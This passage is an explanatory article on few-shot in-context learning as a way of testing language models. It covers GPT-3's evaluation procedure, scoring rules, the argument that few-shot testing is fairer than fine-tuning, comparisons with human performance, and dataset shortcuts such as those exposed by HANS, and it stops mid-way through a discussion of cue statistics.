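# Few-shot in-context learning as a way of testing language models

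## How a language model is tested with examples in its prompt

Few-shot in-context learning means getting a language model to do a task by putting a few solved examples in its input. Researchers use it mostly to test models. They write out the examples, add a question whose answer they already know, and compare the model's answer with the known one. The model's weights do not change. The method came into wide use after Brown, Mann and colleagues used it to test OpenAI's GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

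A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "She unlocked the front", the token "door" might get a probability of 0.9 and "theorem" a probability close to 0. To produce text, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

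The predictions depend on the model's weights (or parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. In pre-training, the first and general stage, a training program runs the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives the true next token a higher probability. GPT-3 was pre-trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. It continues documents and has not been trained to follow requests.

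In 2020 the usual next step was fine-tuning, in which researchers trained the model further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. This changed the model's weights. They then measured the model on a test set, a portion of the same dataset kept out of training. Such a test is in-distribution, because its items come from the same source as the training examples and share their patterns. An out-of-distribution test uses data of another kind, such as tweets for a model fine-tuned on film reviews. A model can score high on the film reviews and low on the tweets, and Brown and colleagues used this gap to argue that few-shot testing was the fairer measure.

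### Prompts and shots

Few-shot testing leaves the weights alone and puts everything about the task into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. A solved example inside the prompt is a demonstration, and the question on which the tester scores the model is the test item. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, give a very small specimen:

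```
2+2: four
4+5: nine
8+0:
```

The top two lines are demonstrations and the last is the test item. The prompt contains no instruction, so only the demonstrations show that the task is addition and that the answer should be a word, not a digit.

The number of demonstrations is called K. Zero-shot testing has K = 0 and relies on an instruction in words. One-shot testing has a single demonstration, and few-shot testing has several. In 2020, Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in all three settings. Their few-shot tests allowed as many demonstrations as would fit into the input, typically 10 to 100. They used "prompt" for only the unsolved last line and called an instruction such as "Translate English to French" the task description. Today "prompt" normally means the whole input.

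In symbols, let x1 to xK be the inputs of the demonstrations, y1 to yK their answers, x the test item and y a possible answer to it. The quantity of interest is then

P(y | x1, y1, ..., xK, yK, x),

the probability that the model gives to y as the continuation of everything to the right of the bar. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, write it in essentially this form. The demonstrations enter only as text to condition on. After fine-tuning, by contrast, the tester would compute P(y | x) with a new set of weights, and the labelled examples would have left their mark in those weights for good. In a few-shot test the mark goes when the prompt goes, and the next test item meets exactly the same model.

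The term "few-shot learning" predates 2020 and can refer more broadly to adapting a model to a task from a small number of labelled examples, even if its weights change. Fine-tuning a model on 16 labelled reviews counts as few-shot learning in this sense, but not in the sense of the GPT-3 work. Surveys draw the boundary differently. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats few-shot learning as a related but separate method because it updates the model's parameters, while Schulhoff and colleagues count few-shot prompting as a special case of few-shot learning that needs no such updates. Ye and colleagues avoid the confusion by using the terms "in-weights" and "in-context" learning. The word "learning" is also open to objection, since the model may have acquired the skill in pre-training. Brown and colleagues meant their terms to leave that question open.

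### The GPT-3 procedure

For each test item, Brown and colleagues drew K examples at random from the task's training set, the labelled data that others would have used for fine-tuning. A few datasets had no training set. For LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, and StoryCloze, which tests choosing the right ending for a short story, they drew from the development set, labelled data that researchers keep for trying out settings. The original Winograd dataset, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, had only one set of data, so the examples and test items both came from it.

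"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 with prompts that contained K examples, each with its correct answer. The examples were separated by one or two newlines depending on the task, and even a choice this small can change a score. For some tasks, the prompt also included an instruction in plain words. The test item came last, without its answer, and the model's answer was scored.

Evaluators also choose how often to redraw the demonstrations. On SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks, Brown and colleagues used 32 demonstrations per problem. They drew a new random set for each problem on six of the tasks, and reused one random set for all problems on each of the other two. Reusing a set lets a lucky or unlucky draw affect the whole task score instead of one answer.

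The context window, the longest sequence that a model can process at once, limited K. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens had to hold the demonstrations, the test item and the answer, so K varied with their length. It was 100 for the short science questions of OpenBookQA, which leaves about 20 tokens for each demonstration. It was 70 for StoryCloze, 15 for LAMBADA and 5 for QuAC, a reading-comprehension dataset built on dialogues. More demonstrations usually helped, but not always, so where a dataset had separate development and test sets, the researchers tried several values of K on the development set and used the best one on the test set.

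Demonstrations can show a model what form an answer should take. In LAMBADA, the right answer is always the final word of a sentence, but the passage alone doesn't indicate this, so a base model also assigns probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the items as sentences with a blank at the end, with the missing word given after each demonstration sentence. GPT-3 got 86.4% right with 15 demonstrations in this format, compared with 76.2% zero-shot. With one demonstration it got 72.5%, which was lower than zero-shot. The zero-shot run used a different format, so the ten-point gain reflects both the demonstrations and the blank.

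Researchers still test language models with examples in the prompt. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best way to compare base models while they are still in training. The study covered 26 small models of 2 billion weights each and 80 tasks in four European languages. It judged each test set-up on whether scores rose as training went on, whether they were clearly above chance, and whether the ranking of models stayed stable from one checkpoint to the next. Set-ups with five demonstrations beat otherwise identical set-ups with none in 70% of comparisons, and the advantage held for three larger models. Qian and colleagues note that a set-up could meet all three criteria and still measure something narrow.

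### Scoring by likelihood

The tester then has to decide whether the model's output is right or wrong. This is hard because the same answer can be worded in many ways, and the best tools for telling whether two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain the widely used testing program lm-eval, call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). To get around it, testers can either fix the possible answers in advance and compare the probabilities the model gives them, or let the model write freely and match its text against a reference answer.

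Comparing probabilities suits multiple-choice questions. One item from the GPT-3 tests begins "My body cast a shadow over the grass because" and offers two endings, "the sun was rising" and "the grass was cut". The tester never asks the model to choose. Software attaches each ending to the prompt in turn and reads off how probable the model makes it. For an answer y made of tokens t1 to tm, after a prompt c, the probability is a product of next-token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

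log P(y | c) = log P(t1 | c) + log P(t2 | c, t1) + ... + log P(tm | c, t1, ..., t(m−1)).

Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more probable string. Computing the sum takes only one run over the prompt plus the answer, because a model of this kind outputs a prediction at every position of its input at once. A one-token option needs no run of its own, because the output for any other option already includes its probability, at the position just after the prompt. Yes-or-no tasks are scored the same way, with the labels turned into meaningful words. For example, Brown and colleagues used "True" and "False" in place of 1 and 0.

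The plain sum has an obvious fault. Every extra token adds another negative number, so short answers have an advantage whatever they say. Testers have several corrections:

- Divide the sum by the number of tokens. Brown and colleagues did this for most tasks.
- Divide it by the number of characters or bytes, which removes the dependence on how a particular model cuts text into tokens.
- Divide the answer's probability by its unconditional probability, meaning its probability after a bare string such as "Answer:" with no question. In logarithms, the division is a subtraction. The result measures how much the question has raised the answer's chances, and statisticians call it pointwise mutual information.

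Suppose an invented test item asks what to cut paper with, and the options are "scissors" and "a kitchen spoon". "Scissors" is one token with a log-probability of −1.2. "A kitchen spoon" is three tokens with log-probabilities of −1.3, −1.5 and −0.2, for a total of −3.0. When the prompt is only the string "Answer:", the two options have total log-probabilities of −9.0 and −10.0.

| Scoring rule | scissors | a kitchen spoon | Winner |
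|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | −1.2 | −3.0 | scissors |
| Average per token | −1.2 | −1.0 | a kitchen spoon |
| Average per character | −0.15 | −0.20 | scissors |
| Raw sum minus unconditional | 7.8 | 7.0 | scissors |

Every row uses the same model probabilities and differs only in the arithmetic applied to them. Under the per-token average, the item counts as wrong because "spoon" is very easy to predict after "a kitchen", which raises the average for the spoon answer. The unconditional rule gets the item right, but only narrowly. If "scissors" were slightly more likely after "Answer:", at −8.0 instead of −9.0, its score would drop to 6.8 and the spoon answer would again score higher.

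Real scores move in the same way. In Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), *Surface Form Competition*, the researchers ran GPT-3 with no demonstrations and changed nothing but the scoring rule. For the unconditional probability they used a short string fitted to each task, such as the word "because", in place of a general "Answer:". These are three of their accuracy figures, in per cent:

| Dataset | Raw probability | Average per token | Divided by unconditional |
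|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage goes on) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| ARC Easy (school science tests) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

The best scoring rule varies by dataset, and the gap between best and worst ranges from 10 to almost 25 points. Dividing by the unconditional probability did best overall, coming first or tying for first on 10 of the 16 test sets with the largest GPT-3. The same rule mostly did best in a smaller trial on two datasets with four demonstrations in the prompt, so the effect is not limited to zero-shot testing.

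Holtzman and colleagues attribute the problem to competition between wordings. One of their questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "whirlpool bath". A model that favors correct answers will put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is not an option, leaving little for the rarer phrase. A wrong option that is a common string can then score higher. Dividing by the unconditional probability compensates for this, because that probability is low for a rare phrase. But it lowers scores on ARC Easy, where many correct answers are stock phrases, which the division penalizes. Brown and colleagues used this division on only three datasets (ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, a set of English exams), after seeing that it raised scores on the development sets.

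Testers also have to choose which string to score. In the cloze formulation, the prompt holds only the question, and each full answer is scored as a continuation. In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the software compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". A hybrid lists the options but scores their full text. Biderman and colleagues compared scoring letters with scoring full text on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, using the same prompt and no demonstrations. Mistral-7B scored 48.3% on the full text and 58.6% on the letters. Falcon-7B, a model of the same size, scored 29.1% on the full text and 25.4% on the letters, which is about what guessing would give. Falcon-7B's letter score doesn't show that it had none of the knowledge the exam asks for, because letter scores partly measure whether a model can tie an answer to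 its label. Qian and colleagues found the cloze formulation much more informative for their small models, but its advantage shrank for the three larger ones.

Accuracy scores each item 1 or 0, so the scissors item counts as fully right under the raw sum. Other options are to record the probability of the correct answer, which is e^−1.2 or about 0.30, or its share of the total probability given to the listed options, which is about 0.86. These measures can show gradual improvement before the correct option overtakes the others, while accuracy cannot. For the small models of Qian and colleagues, the probability of the correct answer was by far the most informative metric.

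Together, such choices can change which model scores better. Qian and colleagues tested six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data, using two set-ups with five demonstrations each. At the end of training, the two set-ups ranked the models in largely reverse order, and the model trained on the web corpus MADLAD-400 came first under one and last under the other. The set-ups differed in five choices, including the formulation, the length correction and the metric, so the comparison does not show which of them caused the reversal.

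### Scoring generated text

When a task has no list of options, as in translation, arithmetic and open questions, the tester lets the model write its own answer. Brown and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial answers (four in their case) and extends the most probable ones, with an adjustment for length. Others use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. A program then compares the output with a reference answer. Exact match requires the same string, F1 measures word overlap, and BLEU, a standard score for translation, counts the short word sequences that the output shares with the reference.

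Exact match works well for arithmetic, where a question like "What is 98 plus 45?" has one correct answer, 143. Trivia answers can be written in several ways, so the model's answer is compared with a list of accepted ones. In the GPT-3 tests, the accepted answers for who painted "Nude Descending a Staircase" include "Marcel Duchamp", "duchamp", "Henri-Robert-Marcel Duchamp" and "R. Mutt", the name he signed on another work. A correct answer that is not on the list gets no credit.

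Demonstrations also show the model what answer format the matching program can read. When a model still wraps its answer in a sentence, testers write rules to extract it, such as a pattern that takes the last number in the output. Biderman and colleagues warn that no one pattern fits every model, and that a pattern written for one model's outputs favours models that answer in the same style. Without the extraction code and the raw outputs, an outsider cannot tell whether a low score means wrong answers or right answers in the wrong format.

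Testers often have to use generation, because many companies that offer models over the internet return only text and hide or restrict the log-probabilities required for likelihood scoring. Generation is also closer to how people use these systems. Likelihood scoring is still useful for small models and for base models, which may favour the right option over the wrong ones long before they can write a usable answer.

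## The 2020 argument that few-shot testing is fairer than fine-tuning

Brown and colleagues gave three reasons for testing GPT-3 without fine-tuning it. Large sets of labelled examples are hard to collect, especially for tasks such as critiquing a short story. A fine-tuned model can pick up accidental patterns in its examples, which raise its score without making it better at the task. And people do not need thousands of examples to learn a language task. The last two reasons concern what a score means, and together they make a case that few-shot testing is fairer.

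The argument below combines points from the paper's introduction and from its later list of the strengths and weaknesses of fine-tuning, few-shot, one-shot and zero-shot testing.

1. The more expressive a model is, and the narrower its training data, the more room it has to exploit spurious correlations. (Introduction.)
2. The scores of fine-tuned models, even when they reach human level, may therefore exaggerate ability at the underlying task. (Introduction.)
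3. Few-shot testing, with frozen weights and few examples, reduces the chance that a model learns an overly narrow distribution. (List of settings, under few-shot.)
4. People can do most new language tasks after a short instruction or a few examples (introduction), so testing a model in the same way makes for a fairer comparison with them (list of settings, in part).

A spurious correlation, or shortcut, is a pattern that predicts the answer in one dataset but is not part of the task. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020), which the GPT-3 paper cites, gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Crowdworkers asked to contradict "the man is sleeping" often just add "not". The word "not" then predicts the label "contradiction" across the dataset, even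 though "the man is not sleeping" follows from "the man is awake". A test set drawn from the same distribution has the same pattern, so a model that relies on it scores well.

A model's expressiveness is the range of patterns it can represent, and it tends to grow with the number of weights. Narrow data have little variety. Fine-tuning combines an expressive model with narrow data, because researchers build large models to learn a lot in pre-training and then train them on one kind of example.

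### Stated and unstated steps

Brown and colleagues state the point about expressiveness and narrow data without qualification, but they say only that scores "may" be exaggerated. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) had already argued that the field's usual practice overestimates success at the general task, and it proposed measuring how quickly a model adapts to a new task.

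The paper gives half a sentence in its list of advantages to the claim that few-shot testing reduces the danger, and none of its experiments test this directly. The researchers left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work, so they had no model with both fine-tuned and few-shot scores to compare.

Nor does this point follow from the claim that models exploit spurious correlations more as they become more expressive and their training data becomes narrower. By that reasoning, GPT-3 had more room for shortcuts, since it had ten times as many weights as any comparable model before it. Any protection has to come from the breadth of the pre-training text, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing zero-shot testing, that breadth doesn't help if a correlation occurs throughout that text. Their demonstrations also came from the tasks' training sets. If "not" often appears with the label "contradiction"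 in a dataset, it will tend to do so in 32 examples drawn from it, although the model has less opportunity to absorb the pattern.

In these passages the researchers use "unfair" and "fairest" to describe comparisons with people. They do not write there that a few-shot score measures a model's ability more accurately. Readers have to infer that from the claim that few-shot testing involves less overfitting, and the premises do not establish it, because overfitting is only one of the things that can make a score misrepresent ability.

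Suppose a model scores 89 after fine-tuning and 72 with demonstrations. If its real ability merits a 75, the few-shot score is the better guide, and shortcuts explain most of the gap. If its ability merits an 85, the fine-tuned score is closer, and the few-shot score is low for some other reason, such as a prompt that did not make the task clear. The argument therefore also assumes that few-shot testing does not introduce errors as large as the one it removes. An awkward prompt can lower a score, and test items that leaked into the pre-training text can raise it.

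Linzen proposed broader changes to fix the same problem. Researchers would never fine-tune on the benchmark itself, and would teach a model the task from a separate dataset, with as little instruction as possible. Experts would write the test items so that shortcuts fail. Leaderboards would set the amount of pre-training text, in some cases below 100 million words. The GPT-3 tests also used few examples, but usually took them from the benchmark itself, and GPT-3 was pre-trained on far more text than any such limit would allow.

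### The authors' own reservations

Brown and colleagues claimed less for few-shot testing than the reconstructed argument does. They wrote that they were comparing the settings "not as competing alternatives, but as different problem settings", which trade performance on particular benchmarks against the number of examples needed. They listed results far below those of the best fine-tuned models as one drawback of few-shot testing. They highlighted the few-shot scores because many came close to the best fine-tuned ones, which is a reason about performance rather than fairness.

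"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggested that one-shot, or sometimes even zero-shot, testing was a fairer comparison with people than few-shot testing. One-shot testing resembles the way requesters hand out work on sites such as Mechanical Turk, where a worker commonly gets one demonstration. Zero-shot testing is closest to how people are given a task like translation into French, which an instruction alone can fully explain. For other tasks, the paper suggested that zero-shot testing could be "unfairly hard", even for people. For example, someone told only to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash cannot know what columns it should have.

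The conference proceedings abstract by Brown and colleagues omits a sentence, included in the longer version, about people generally being able to do a new language task from a few examples or simple instructions. The comparison with people was more a motive for the work than a result of it.

### The SuperGLUE result

The best-known test of GPT-3 against fine-tuned models used SuperGLUE, a suite of eight tasks. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) assembled it in *SuperGLUE* after fine-tuned systems overtook non-expert people on an older suite, GLUE. The main comparison was between GPT-3, given 32 demonstrations per task, and BERT-Large, a 2018 model with about 300 million weights, fine-tuned on the suite's roughly 125,000 training examples. The table gives the average over all eight tasks and the scores on six of them, along with Wang and colleagues' estimates of how well people do.

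| Test | Best fine-tuned system | Fine-tuned BERT-Large | GPT-3, 32 demonstrations | People (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE average | 89.0 | 69.0 | 71.8 | 89.8 |
| COPA (choosing a cause or an effect) | 94.8 | 70.6 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| ReCoRD (filling a gap after reading a news story) | 93.3 | 72.0 | 91.1 | 91.7 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 93.8 | 64.6 | 80.1 | 100.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 91.0 | 77.4 | 76.4 | 89.0 |
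| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 92.5 | 71.7 | 69.0 | 93.6 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same sense twice) | 76.1 | 69.6 | 49.4 | 80.0 |

GPT-3 beat BERT-Large on average and on four of the eight tasks. Brown and colleagues reported that it needed fewer than eight demonstrations per task to beat BERT-Large overall, although they measured this on development data, while BERT-Large's score came from the test set. These results were startling in 2020 because GPT-3's weights had not been adjusted for any of the tasks.

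These scores do not show which method of testing is fairer, because the models differed in size as well as in how they were tested. GPT-3 had more than 500 times as many weights as BERT-Large, and one NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Brown and colleagues objected that comparing it with much smaller models was unfair. The best fine-tuned system scored 17 points higher than GPT-3, although no comparable model at the time had more than about a tenth of GPT-3's weights. The scores are consistent both with the view that overfitting made the fine-tuned system look better than it was, at 89.0, and with a sceptic's view that few-shot testing understated GPT-3's ability, at 71.8.

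WiC is a difficult case for treating few-shot scores as a measure of ability. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about what guessing would give on a task with two possible answers, while BERT-Large reached 69.6% after training on about 6,000 examples. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings without success and noticed that GPT-3 was also weak on other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. They suggested that its design might be to blame, since GPT-3 processes text in one direction only, while BERT uses the words on both sides of each position. The score alone does not show whether a model lacks the ability or has it but does not use it on this prompt.

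A later result suggests caution about low scores in general. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) reported that ChatGPT, tested without demonstrations, scored 64.6% on WiC and only 58.0% on COPA, where GPT-3 had scored 92.0% with 32 demonstrations. It seems unlikely that the newer model was worse at judging cause and effect, so the test set-up probably accounts for much of that gap.

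### How few examples people need

The premise about people combines two claims, that people pick up a language task from very little and that a model given equally little can be fairly compared with them.

The evidence for the first claim is good. For *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired crowdworkers to do the nine GLUE tasks. For each task, workers read short instructions and practised on 20 examples with answers they could check. Five workers then labelled each test item, and their majority vote counted as the human answer. People averaged 87.1, against 80.5 for BERT-Large after fine-tuning on training sets of up to 393,000 examples. When BERT was limited to at most 500 training examples per task, up to 25 times as many as the workers had, its average fell to 68.5.

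One of the nine tasks also shows how a large training set can give a model an advantage over people. The task was to judge whether two questions from the website Quora are paraphrases, and BERT got 89.3% right while people got 80.4%. Nangia and Bowman had found it hard to write concise instructions that matched the dataset's labels, and they thought people might learn its subtle definitions if they saw more data. BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs. With 1,000 pairs, it got 77.8%, below the human score. Linzen called comparisons of this kind "arguably unfair", because fine-tuned models see hundreds of thousands of examples produced by the same process as the test, while people have only their general understanding of language. He imagined a fairer experiment in which people would get as much exposure to a dataset's quirks as the models do.

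The complaint against fine-tuning holds for comparisons with people, but it does not follow that one-shot or zero-shot testing should replace it. For four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, the crowdworkers behind the human estimate first practised on 30 examples with written guidelines, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the real test. For a fifth task, RTE, the estimate came from Nangia and Bowman, whose workers practised on 20 examples. Both numbers are closer to GPT-3's 32 demonstrations than to one or none. On these five tasks, few-shot testing therefore matched the human figures better than the settings Brown and colleagues thought fairest.

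The human and GPT-3 tests still matched only loosely. On the same five tasks, five workers voted on each item, which removes many individual mistakes, while GPT-3's answers had no such correction. Other features of the human tests lowered the estimate of human accuracy or made it less certain. Declerck and colleagues point out that on most tasks people answered only a small part of the test set. On BoolQ, they answered 100 questions, or about 3%. Pay on ReCoRD averaged $3.60 an hour, which may have reduced accuracy.

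### What each side knows beforehand

The second claim, about equal footing, is weakened by how much text models are trained on before the test. Linzen estimated, from studies of children's surroundings, that a person hears or reads fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. In one study, recordings of a professor's child between 9 and 24 months old contained about eight million words heard or spoken. Children in poorer Western families get perhaps three million a year. T5, the leading fine-tuned model of early 2020, was pre-trained on about 130 billion words, more than a thousand times Linzen's upper limit, and GPT-3 was pre-trained on even more.

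Linzen accepts that children also learn by seeing and handling the world, which is a common reason for dismissing word counts, but he doubts that any plausible amount of this experience could make up for a gap that size. He proposes testing this by building models that also learn from images and interaction.

Brown and colleagues concede that GPT-3 is a step towards human efficiency only at test time, since in pre-training it is trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. K is the number of examples in the prompt, so it excludes everything the model learned earlier. People also bring years of experience to a "few-shot" task, and Brown and colleagues admit that it is not clear what people learn from scratch either.

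Giving a model and a person the same number of examples, K, makes sense if the tester wants to know whether a system can take up a new task quickly, given what it has already learned. Pre-training is then the model's counterpart of schooling. But matching K is almost no help if the tester wants to know whether a model learns language as efficiently as a person. The argument for few-shot testing depends only on the first question, though phrases such as "human-like learning" can lead readers to think it also covers the second.

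### Instructions and practice

The opposite unfairness, where people get help that the model does not, is easier to fix. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024; first released as a preprint in 2022) took up a dispute about sentences such as "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts ...". The verb after "daughters" must be singular because its subject is "the boy", but the nouns on either side of "the boy" are plural. *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) had tested Transformers, the family of networks that includes GPT-3, on such sentences. The models did worse than chance on this arrangement, which was the hardest.

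The human results came from an earlier experiment in Italian, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Its participants had instructions, 40 training trials and feedback after every trial, while the models received only the start of the sentence.

Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion weights, a prompt of two or eight correct sentences, such as "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable," which was closer to the training the people received. None of the sentences came from the hardest condition, and they shared no nouns or verbs with the test items. Lampinen then compared the probabilities the model gave to the singular and plural verbs. In the hardest condition, Chinchilla's error rate was 91.8% with no prompt, 19.2% with two sentences and 15.8% with eight. In every condition, it made fewer errors with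 two sentences than the people did. A related model with 7 billion weights also made fewer errors than they did.

Even a prompt with no nested sentences brought the errors well below the human level. Lampinen concluded that the examples helped mainly by setting a context of correct sentences, which internet text often does not provide. On this view, a base model's poor result on a zero-shot test may have little to do with its abilities.

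He also reanalyzed the human data and found that people were not clearly better than chance the first time they saw the hardest sentences after training. They seemed to improve with repetition, but only 55 people finished the experiment, each saw the hardest kind five times, and the trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). This is too little evidence to show that people learned during the test, but their first attempts undermine the assumption that they could handle these sentences from the start.

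The two tests were still in different languages, and people looked for grammatical errors while models chose the next verb. The result also does not show whether a model could handle such sentences after training on only as much language as a person encounters. Within those limits, the case for few-shot testing is strong, because just adding a few lines of text took the same model from far below chance to better than people.

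Lampinen concludes that testers should give the model whatever the human participants had. If the participants saw examples, the prompt should contain examples. If the experimenters refined their training materials in pilot runs, testers may have to refine the prompt as well. Testers should also try several prompts and run the human experiment instead of assuming what people can do. By this rule, no value of K is the fairest in general, so there is no reason to always prefer zero-shot, one-shot or few-shot testing.

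Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call the underlying mistake "auxiliary oversight", which means missing the outside factors that can make a competent model perform badly. In follow-up work on a different task, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, tested whether models would apply what they knew about a familiar category to an invented member of it. Earlier zero-shot tests had found failures. Examples and instructions helped, but after a small rewording of the task, some models relied on superficial cues in the prompt. So a better-matched test can also confirm that a weakness is real, and examples can give a model new cues to exploit.

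Some researchers choose zero-shot testing. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022), a study of how people and models grasp implied meaning, gave models nearly the same instructions as the human participants and no demonstrations. The goal was to measure knowledge that came from training, and demonstrations would have mixed in adaptation to the task. That is a coherent aim, and few-shot testing would be less fair for it than zero-shot testing.

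It is hard to test people zero-shot. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), each participant answered a single test question, and any qualification questions came afterwards so that they could not serve as practice. The researchers called this condition "perhaps even contrived", since most experiments give participants some trials to familiarise themselves with the task. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, largely matched people in the few-shot setting but did worse than people in the zero-shot setting. The researchers still did not dismiss the zero-shot results, because studies of other tasks and of models of various sizes had also consistently found models insensitive to their instructions.

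## Whether prompted models generalise better than fine-tuned ones

Brown and colleagues supported their case against fine-tuning with studies in which models scored well on a benchmark and badly on closely related data. Three of these studies, from 2018 and 2019, measured how far shortcuts could inflate a score. They tested no prompted models, so they are evidence that ordinary test scores are too high, but not that few-shot scores are less inflated. Later researchers compared prompting with fine-tuning directly, and their results depended largely on whether they used the same model for both.

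### Shortcuts in inference datasets

In natural language inference datasets, each example is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. For SNLI and MultiNLI, two large examples of such datasets, crowdworkers read each premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that must be true, one that might be true and one that cannot be. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets about 35%. It should have done no better than guessing, because whether a hypothesis follows depends on the premise.

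The workers' wording gave clues to the label. Their contradictions often contained "nobody" or "never", as well as the "not" in Linzen's example. When they wrote hypotheses that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose, which made those hypotheses longer. The word "cat" was a sign of a contradiction, probably because so many SNLI premises describe photographs of dogs. The instructions may have added other clues, because their sample answer mentioned animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" both became signs that the hypothesis follows from the premise.

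Gururangan's team then split each test set into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best of the three models they retrained, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap was wider on MultiNLI, where it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. The overall scores therefore exaggerated what the models could do. But DIIN had also learned part of the task, since it got about twice as many hard items right as guessing would, whereas a model that used only the clues in the hypothesis would have failed on most of them.

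Replacing the crowdworkers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in datasets written by language models. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a study of ways to train around such clues, "not" and "nobody" still top the list of words that signal a contradiction.

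### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

Some shortcuts use both the premise and the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MultiNLI answered "follows" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but it also wrongly predicts that it follows from "The actor was paid by the judge". Of the 392,702 training examples in MultiNLI, 2,158 support the rule and only 261 contradict it.

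To find out, the researchers built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The word-overlap rule gives the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the rest. They trained three models on MultiNLI alone and fine-tuned a fourth, BERT, on the same dataset. On the half where the rule fails, the models mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set but 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

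People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI, but in a different way from models. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well whether the word-overlap rule gave the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%), so they were not using it.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, making it about 8% larger. BERT now did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI score did not fall. It was less reliable on kinds of sentence held out of the added data. For example, it got 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis did follow, probably because the added data still contained many passives where it did not. The experiment still shows that fine-tuning need not produce the shortcut. BERT had learned enough grammar in pre-training to tell subjects from objects, but almost no MultiNLI examples required it to use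 that grammar.

A short prompt might be safer because it would usually contain no evidence about a rare shortcut. By the same counts, 32 demonstrations drawn at random from MultiNLI have only about a 16% chance of including any that support the word-overlap rule and a 2% chance of including any that contradict it. Short prompts protect less against common patterns like "not", and a shortcut that does get into the demonstrations can mislead a model, as happened to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *DecodingTrust* (2023).

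### A benchmark score made of cues

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a case where a fine-tuned model's whole score seems to come from shortcuts. Each test item gives a claim and a reason, and the model must choose between two warrants, the unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT-Large, fine-tuned on only 1,210 examples, scored 77% in the best of 20 runs, with a median of 71%. Untrained people scored 80%.

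Niven and Kao measured how much a single word could help. A cue applies to an item if it appears in one warrant and not the other. Its coverage, ξ, is the share of items to which it applies, and its productivity, π, is the share of those items where it appears in the correct warrant. A program that picks the warrant with the cue, and guesses when the cue does not apply, will on average score

πξ + ½(1 − ξ).

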